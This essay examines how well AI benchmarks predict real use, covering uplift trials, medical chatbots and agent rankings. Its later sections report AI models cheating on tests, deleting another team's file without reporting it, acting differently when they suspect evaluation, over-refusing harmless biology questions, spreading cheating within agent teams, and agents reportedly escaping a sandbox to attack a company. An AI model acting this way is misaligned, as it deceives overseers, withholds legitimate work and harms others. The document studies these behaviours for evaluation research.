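A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

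METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because they leave out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

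The measurements had problems too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of a different quality when they used AI, for example by writing more or fewer tests and more or less documentation.

Asking people how much AI helps them doesn't require a comparison group working without AI, but the answers may be too high. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew that people had overestimated the benefit in the past. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

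Another solution is to compare two models instead of comparing AI with no AI, so that researchers don't need to recruit people willing to work without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result comes from a pilot with a single task, but it is direct evidence that a newer model can be more useful in practice.

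Such trials matter more as tests become less informative about the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Faster coding doesn't always lead a company to finish more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both simple assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a separate study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software. A model's coding score can't reveal a review bottleneck,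 because the bottleneck depends on how many people are available to review the code.

### People using chatbots for medical decisions

People using a model can also get a question wrong that the model alone would get right. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They had to name the possible conditions and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

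Some participants discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
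| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots, but was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, equivalent to a success rate of about 48% rather than 34%.

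The first three rows of the table show the loss in two stages. The share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from about 95% to 69% when a participant, rather than the researchers, described the symptoms. It then fell to less than 34.5% when participants wrote their final answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later.

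Participants also had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their answers were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. The advice was also sometimes inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

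Ordinary medical benchmarks didn't predict which scenarios would go badly. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. The study included only three models, too few to show whether MedQA ranks models correctly.

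Simulated participants did not reliably predict how real ones would perform. A second language model playing the patient did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3%. Its results were unrelated to theirs on conditions and only weakly related on actions.

The data come from 2024, and today's models may be better at asking for missing information. The participants also weren't ill, so they may have taken less care than real patients would. But the study shows that people who use an accurate model can do no better than people who use an internet search.

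The exam format can distort medical scores in either direction. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) followed up a report that ChatGPT Health had recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The earlier study used an exam-style prompt that banned follow-up questions and required one of four letters as the answer. In the follow-up's first experiment, which used new scenarios, messages in a patient's own style raised the accuracy of five other models by 6.4 points. On one asthma case, three of these models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to give a letter, but in every attempt when they could write freely.

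Their second experiment used the original study's 60 cases and six models, and here free replies did slightly worse:

| Request | Reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | Letter | 81.8% |
| Patient-style message with the same facts | Free text | 78.7% |
| Patient-style message with the same facts | Letter | 84.4% |

Part of the difference between free-text and letter answers came from the marking. On the four clear emergencies, the models appeared to recommend too little urgency in 17% of replies to the exam-style prompt and in 50% of free-text replies. But in all those free-text failures, the model advised the patient to see a doctor the same day. In 60% of all free-text replies to these cases, the model made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report first. A real conversation would continue from there, but in a single-turn test, the reply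 is marked as it stands.

When a patient-style message contained all the facts, its wording had little effect on accuracy. This suggests that participants in Bean and colleagues' study lost more accuracy by leaving out symptoms and overlooking good suggestions than by writing like laypeople. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models and cases.

### Benchmark scores and human preference

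Many models are used mostly for everyday requests, where people judge replies by which one they prefer. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared such preferences with scores on 160 benchmarks. In the study, 2,104 people compared replies from four sizes of Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, with those of GPT-3.5 in more than 13,000 conversations.

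Scores on most benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences. But for requests that tested safety or tried to provoke dishonest or harmful replies, most of the correlations were negative. For help with language and for open questions, preferences correlated little with most benchmarks.

Four models are too few to establish much. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match exactly one time in 24. The four also differed mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size would correlate. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the correlations as having three underlying dimensions, which is the most that data from four models can have. They also warn against reading too much into their predictions. The study is therefore mostly of historical interest, as evidence that in one family of models, those with higher scores usually gave replies that people liked better.

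Among Ren and colleagues' chat models, the more capable ones tended to do better on MT-Bench, although a language model rather than a person judges the answers. But ranking strong models by market share can give a different order from the benchmarks, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Fradkin's marketplace data. Market share is only a rough measure of which replies people prefer.

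### The "evaluation gap"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, concludes that current tests don't reliably reflect how AI systems perform in real-world settings. It calls this an "evaluation gap" and says it arises because many tests are out of date, affected by contamination or limited to a narrow set of tasks. It adds that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system will be in practice.

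Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent's code worked but needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it. They also cite research in which a model's accuracy when working alone didn't reliably predict how well people did with its help. They call the evidence on AI's effect on people's productivity inconclusive. Some studies found that developers completed certain tasks 20% to 30% faster with AI, and others found gains in customer service, consulting and writing, but METR's first trial found a 19% slowdown.

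The report came out in February 2026, so its evidence on productivity is already dated. METR's later estimates are weak evidence of a speed-up. But METR's newer patch review supports the report's conclusion, and it covers more tasks and models than METR's earlier review, which covered one model and 18 tasks.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, make a stronger claim. They collected 28 cases in which systems with good test results disappointed in use, and concluded that the problem is systematic. They identify three causes:

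- a convenient measure replaces the outcome that matters, such as passing tests instead of writing secure code;
- a test measures success with AI at one moment, but not whether people keep their skills;
- an average hides poor results for some groups of people.

A collection of failures can't show how common failure is, and several of the cases don't involve language models. One is a hospital system that missed 67% of sepsis cases. Their definition of *utility* is more useful:

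utility = what a person can achieve with the system − what they could achieve without it

By this measure, the chatbots in the medical study did not detectably help users choose an action, and they made users worse at naming conditions. This was true even of Llama 3, which had the highest accuracy at naming conditions on its own (99.2%). The measure requires a comparison group that works without the system. Benchmarks have no such group, and METR found it increasingly hard to recruit one.

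### Ranking agents by predictive validity

Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by how well their results carry over to new conditions, instead of by average score. They call this predictive validity and define it as the correlation between an agent's rank on the original test and its rank on a new one. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it predicts results on another test, not outcomes at work.

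Patel and colleagues draw their evidence from a competition with 149 teams, whose agents handled the maintenance of industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on a public test before the organisers ran a hidden one. For planning tasks, the public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 among 20 teams. For carrying out the tasks, they correlated at −0.13 among 13 teams. The interval for this second correlation runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so Patel and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

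They propose three tests, each with a larger change from the original benchmark:

1. **Held-out tasks.** Rank the agents on part of the benchmark and check the ranking on the rest.
2. **A different kind of equipment.** Rank the agents on five of the benchmark's six subsets and check the ranking on the sixth. Repeat this for every subset.
3. **Altered requests.** Reword the request, rename a machine, express the dates differently or add irrelevant details, without changing the task.

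Agents would then receive a combined score:

score = α × average result − β × variation in rank − γ × spread of results across tasks

The variation in rank is the standard deviation of an agent's position across the three tests. The spread is the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of an agent's results on individual tasks. Patel and colleagues would choose the weights α, β and γ so that the score best predicts rankings on the second and third tests.

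The last term works poorly if tasks are scored only as pass or fail. The interquartile range is then 1 for any agent that passes between 25% and 75% of tasks, and 0 for any other agent. An agent at 74% would get the full penalty, while agents at 76% and 10% would get none. Scoring tasks on a scale would reduce this problem.

Patel and colleagues also state what results would count against their view. Their case needs all four of these conditions to hold:

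- the original ranking correlates below 0.85 with the new one on at least two of the three tests;
- one of the top three agents drops out of the top five in at least 10% of the splits;
- agents with higher averages tend to have less stable ranks, with a correlation above 0.2;
- the top ten by the new score and the top ten by average have an overlap below 0.85, measured as the agents in both lists divided by the agents in either.

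The fourth condition is easy to meet, because two lists that differ by a single agent share 9 of the 11 agents named across them, or 0.82. The first condition is harder to judge from the competition, because the interval for the planning result reaches the 0.85 threshold.

Nobody has run the main experiment. The evidence so far comes from industrial maintenance, and much of it comes from unpublished student projects. Patel and colleagues also have no data linking the rankings to results at work, such as how often a human operator overrules an agent. Their three tests could show that a ranking is fragile, but a ranking that passes all of them might still fail to predict how well agents perform in a real factory.

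### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

A test can overstate how well every model will do in real work and still rank the models correctly. If every model's success rate at work were 60% of its test score, Ash's score of 80 would correspond to a success rate of 48%, and Cedar's 78 to 46.8%. The firm would greatly overestimate how much work either model could do, but it would be right that Ash was slightly better.

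The order changes only if one model loses more than another and the difference exceeds the gap between their scores. Let d be the number of points a model loses between test and use. If Ash scores higher than Cedar on the test, Cedar does better in use when

d(Ash) − d(Cedar) > score(Ash) − score(Cedar)

If Ash scores 80 on a benchmark and Cedar scores 78, Cedar would overtake Ash in real work if Ash lost 24 points there and Cedar lost 21. A model that scored 50 would have to lose over 30 points less than Ash to overtake it. Benchmark rankings are therefore much more likely to hold for models with very different scores than for the closely matched models a buyer is choosing between.

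The planning results in the competition fit this pattern. Scores fell by an average of 11.3 points from the public test to the hidden one, but the two rankings of the teams still agreed fairly well. They might have agreed better if the public test had separated the teams more clearly, since the 20 teams had only eight different scores on it.

METR's patch review has an example of each kind of error. METR estimated each model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, once from the automated tests and once from the maintainers' decisions:

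| Model | Automated tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests overstated every model's level. Both methods put Claude 4.5 Sonnet first, but GPT-5 fell from second place to joint last, and the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.46. The exact order is uncertain because METR had to extrapolate beyond the task lengths in the benchmark, and a difference of a few minutes could be noise. GPT-5's fall probably isn't noise alone, since it matches the maintainers' low opinion of its code.

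A firm that only needs a shortlist of models can tolerate wrong estimates of their success rates. A firm deciding how many staff to assign to checking a model's work can't, but it can measure the success rate itself with a fairly small trial. If it tries Cedar on 100 typical tasks and has its accountants judge the results, the margin of error is at most about ±10 points. That is accurate enough to tell a success rate of 78% from one of 50%, but far too rough to choose between Ash and Cedar.

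## Conduct that capability scores do not show

A trial on 100 typical tasks would show the accountancy firm how often Cedar gets the accounts right, but not necessarily how. When a set of accounts doesn't balance, Cedar could find the missing invoice, report that it can't, or invent an entry that makes the totals agree. Software that checks only the totals would accept the invented entry.

A good model can do any of these, but a vector of capability scores contains little information about which one it tends to do.

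### Ability and willingness to cheat

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model satisfies the check on a task while defeating its purpose. A model has to find a shortcut before it can take one, so

cheating rate = P(finds a shortcut) × P(takes it, once found)

A model's cheating rate is how often it finds a shortcut multiplied by how often it takes one it has found. The first factor depends mostly on capability and the second on propensity. Suppose two models, Ash and Cedar, each find a shortcut in 90% of runs. When they find one, Ash takes it 1% of the time and Cedar 60%, so their cheating rates are 0.9% and 54%. The two could have the same score on a benchmark without shortcuts.

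A weak model that finds a shortcut in only 5% of runs, and always takes it, has a cheating rate of 5%. It looks far better behaved than Cedar, although it is more willing to cheat. If a later version finds more shortcuts and is just as willing to take them, its cheating rate will rise.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. This public record of safety tests includes cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams.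 It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
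| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top of this table are small compared with the uncertainty. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the OpenAI models' rate or to Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

An average over 25 scenarios also does not show which scenarios a model cheats on. A rate of 4% could mean that the model cheats once in 25 runs on every scenario, or that it cheats every time on one scenario and never on the others. A model of the second kind would be a bad choice for a firm whose work resembles that scenario.

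Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in its relations with them. But according to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### Whether conduct follows capability

Across the whole field, more capable models seem to cheat less. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the top five places on its capability index in October 2026. These two companies also made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. The best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes or plans to publish its parameters) was 12 points behind the leader on the index. The four open-weight models that Gray Swan tested, which were developed by Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot (InternetUA, 2026), cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of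 runs.

This pattern could come from the developers rather than from capability. A company with more money and staff can spend more both on making its models capable and on training them not to cheat. Comparing models from one developer removes some of that difference:

| Model | Standing on the capability index | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Highest in July 2026 | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Highest in October 2026, with 58 | 4.1% |

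Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* is the source of the July ranking. Both models led the field in their time, but the older one cheated more than three times as often, so leading the index doesn't determine how often a model cheats. The newer model is also more capable, which fits the idea that capability and conduct improve together, but two models are too few to show whether they do.

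The comparison is also weak because the index value of 58 is for Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, and the same model scores 35 at low effort. A fair comparison of conduct with capability needs both measured at the same effort setting.

The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, has cheating rates for models that are closer together. It looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something that the rules explicitly banned. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report, gives the rates:

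| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate did not rise or fall steadily over the three OpenAI versions. Each had 475 runs, and the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real if the Claude models had a similar number of runs. According to 茄子, AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on its capability.

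Both Claude models cheated less than all three OpenAI models in this test, while in Gray Swan's test four OpenAI models cheated less than any Claude model. The tests used different model versions, so changes in the companies' training may explain the different results. The tasks also differed, and a model that stays within the limits of a hacking exercise may still delete another team's file.

Models rank differently on other kinds of conduct. Gray Swan also tests resistance to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, although they cheated more often than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More capable models can even behave worse. Among the older chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic.

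### Admitting ignorance, flattering and refusing

Suppose two models, Ash and Cedar, each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. On the other 40, Ash makes up an answer every time, and Cedar responds "I don't know". Their accuracy is the same, but a user can trust the answers Cedar gives and has to check all of Ash's.

The Artificial Analysis index captures some of this difference by giving up to five points for a low hallucination rate. At the extremes, Cedar would get all five and Ash none, a larger gap than the three points between the first and third models in October. But Ash could make up the loss with better coding, and the index value would then not show that the two models treat the limits of their knowledge differently.

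That index does not include sycophancy, which Gray Swan measures separately. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has a rate of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are tactics that manipulate users. The rates depend on how strongly each set of scenarios encourages the behaviour, so they do not show that the model is more manipulative than sycophantic. Each figure is useful only when compared with other models' results on the same test.

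Refusals show how much one number can hide even within a single kind of conduct. *RefusalBench* tests models on questions about biological research, some clearly dangerous and some harmless. Nine models refused at least 95% of the dangerous ones, so they look equally safe by that measure. On harmless questions, their refusal rates ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark's main measure is

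J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

J is at least 0.92 for Grok 4.20 and at most 0.09 for Kimi K2.6. A biologist could get ordinary work done with Grok 4.20 but hardly any with Kimi K2.6.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index, separate from the firm's capability index. It is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the first. Averaging still loses information. With an illustrative weight of two-thirds on refusals, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 80. A model that refuses 75% and answers 90% also scores 80, although it fails to refuse two and a half times as many harmful requests.

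The Safety Index can also reflect filters outside the model. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, which may have filters that block a request, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without such filters. This imitates what a determined attacker would face, but a difference in score may come from the filters rather than the models.

### Instructions and the detection of cheating

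Unlike a model's knowledge of chemistry, its cheating rate can change greatly with a few words in the prompt. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. One set had no rule against cheating, another included a request to solve the task legitimately, and the strictest included a list of banned behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% without a rule to 8.5% under the strictest instructions.

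Under the strict instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warning seemed to increase cheating in four of them. These increases may be noise, because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so one extra case of cheating raises a model's rate by more than 4 points. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for published solutions towards probing the test system, so a prompt that blocks one shortcut may lead a model to look for another.

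Cheating can also inflate the capability score. When no rule forbade cheating, the models passed an average of 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. For some models, the pass rate was as much as five times the legitimate rate. The hacking-skill entry in a score vector may therefore partly reflect a willingness to cheat, which makes it a poor measure of either skill or willingness.

These figures are much higher than those from earlier audits. Kouremetis cites an audit by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. Differences in the models, the tasks and how thoroughly the auditors searched could each explain much of the gap. AISI used a language model to search its records for cheating, and treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. Asking the models what they had done didn't solve the problem, because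 they did not always admit it. Reading their written reasoning didn't solve it either.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by building shortcuts into command-line tasks so that software can detect their use. The firm could do the same by leaving an editable copy of the expected totals in a folder and recording whether Cedar changes it. This catches every use of the planted shortcut but misses any shortcut the tester didn't think of. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses shortcuts closer to those in ordinary work, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from information stored alongside the task. The lowest cheating rate among 13 models was 0%, so not every capable model cheats whenever it can.

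### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes pre-release safety testing less reliable.

Suspicion matters only if it changes what a model does. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, s its cheating rate in those runs, and u its rate in the others. Then

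measured rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and cheats in 2% of all runs. If suspicion makes no difference, it also cheats in 2% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test. If it never cheats when it suspects a test, all the cheating comes from the remaining 10% of runs, and it cheats in 20% of those. The measured rate is the same in both cases, but a firm whose requests rarely look like tests could see ten times as much cheating in the second.

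Looking at s and u separately helps only a little. Testers usually detect suspicion from the model's written reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. The scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the most tempting, and then s and u would differ even if suspicion had no effect. A cleaner experiment keeps the task the same and randomly varies the clues that it is a test, for example by using either realistic company names or obvious placeholders.

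A model's awareness that it is being tested usually distorts capability scores less than measures of conduct. A model that recognises a maths test still has to work out the answers, but most models can behave well for the length of a test. Capability scores can still mislead when a model has a reason to do badly, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected in this way.

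### Evidence from real use

A developer can make a test resemble real use by taking past conversations from users who have allowed this, removing personal details, and having a new model write the next reply. People or another model then check the replies for flattery, made-up facts or false claims of having finished a task. The requests contain fewer of the usual clues that a model is being tested, and they occur in the same proportions as in real use.

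Such a test needs many conversations to find rare conduct. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, the developer has to replay about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because the developer also has to recreate the files and websites the agent was using, and any flaw in the copy could reveal the test to the agent. Buyers and outside researchers rarely have the conversations needed to run such a test.

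Outsiders can collect complaints instead. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories:

| Type of misconduct | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
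| Reward hacking | 6.0% |

About a fifth of the reports describe significant or severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a rate of misconduct because the number of tasks that went well is unknown. Users also notice some failures, such as a deleted folder, more easily than others, such as a false total. The reports are still useful for choosing what to test. Users complained about overeagerness seven times as often as about reward hacking, so a buyer who tested only for reward hacking could miss the problem that users report most.

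### Agents in teams

Firms increasingly run several agents together, and a test of one agent may not predict what a team does. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each agent independently cheats with probability p when it meets a tempting task, the chance that at least one of N agents cheats is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each agent independently has a 4.1% chance of showing a behaviour, the chance that at least one shows it is 34% for ten agents and 98% for a hundred. If each agent's chance is only 0.8%, the figure for a hundred agents is still 55%.

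Agents that can see each other's work don't act independently, however. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents who rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat:

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat by a teammate | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
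| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, but none on the current one | 70% |
| No cheat on the earlier problem or the current one | 32% |

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because Vaid varied what the agents saw, the differences show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. The cheating rates themselves generalise less well, because these tasks were unusually tempting. Even with an empty record of teammates' work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round when they knew that passing the visible tests was enough.

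Teams might also act less safely without any copying. If one instance of Cedar enters the invoices and another adds up the totals, each could leave a missing invoice for the other to report, so neither would report it.

Faisal describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A cheating rate for one isolated agent would not have described how this group behaved.

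### Adding conduct to the score vector

A defender of score vectors can reply that these tests of conduct are benchmarks too. They have fixed scenarios and a scoring rule, so an analyst can add a cheating rate, a sycophancy rate and two refusal rates to the vector.

Reporting conduct scores alongside capability scores would fix an omission. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 62 points apart on Gray Swan's test, and a buyer who saw that gap would not treat them as interchangeable, however close their other scores were. Gray Swan already publishes something like a set of conduct scores in its tracker, which has 17 benchmarks.

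Adding a conduct score to a set of capability scores can have little effect on the measured distance between two models. With thirteen standardised benchmarks, the expected squared distance between two random models is 26. If two models match on twelve capability benchmarks but differ by three standard deviations in cheating, their squared distance is only 9, so they would still appear similar. An index has the same problem, because a gain in coding can cancel out a rise in cheating. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, conduct and what a developer discloses separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

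Adding more entries would not help if the tests miss the conduct in question. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree, so an entry for "bias" or "refusal" from one test may not predict the result of another. A model's cheating rate may also change with the prompt, or when it works in a team of agents rather than alone. If models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, every entry for conduct could be too favourable. Developers may also train a model against a published test until its score improves, without changing its conduct elsewhere. Keeping the scenarios private makes this harder, but developers could still train on similar ones.

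The accountancy firm can reduce some of these problems by adding its own check to the trial, for example by including 20 sets of accounts, in the same format as its ordinary work, that can't balance because an invoice is missing. It can then count how often Cedar invents an entry. If Cedar reports the missing invoice all 20 times, its true rate of inventing entries could still be as high as 14%.
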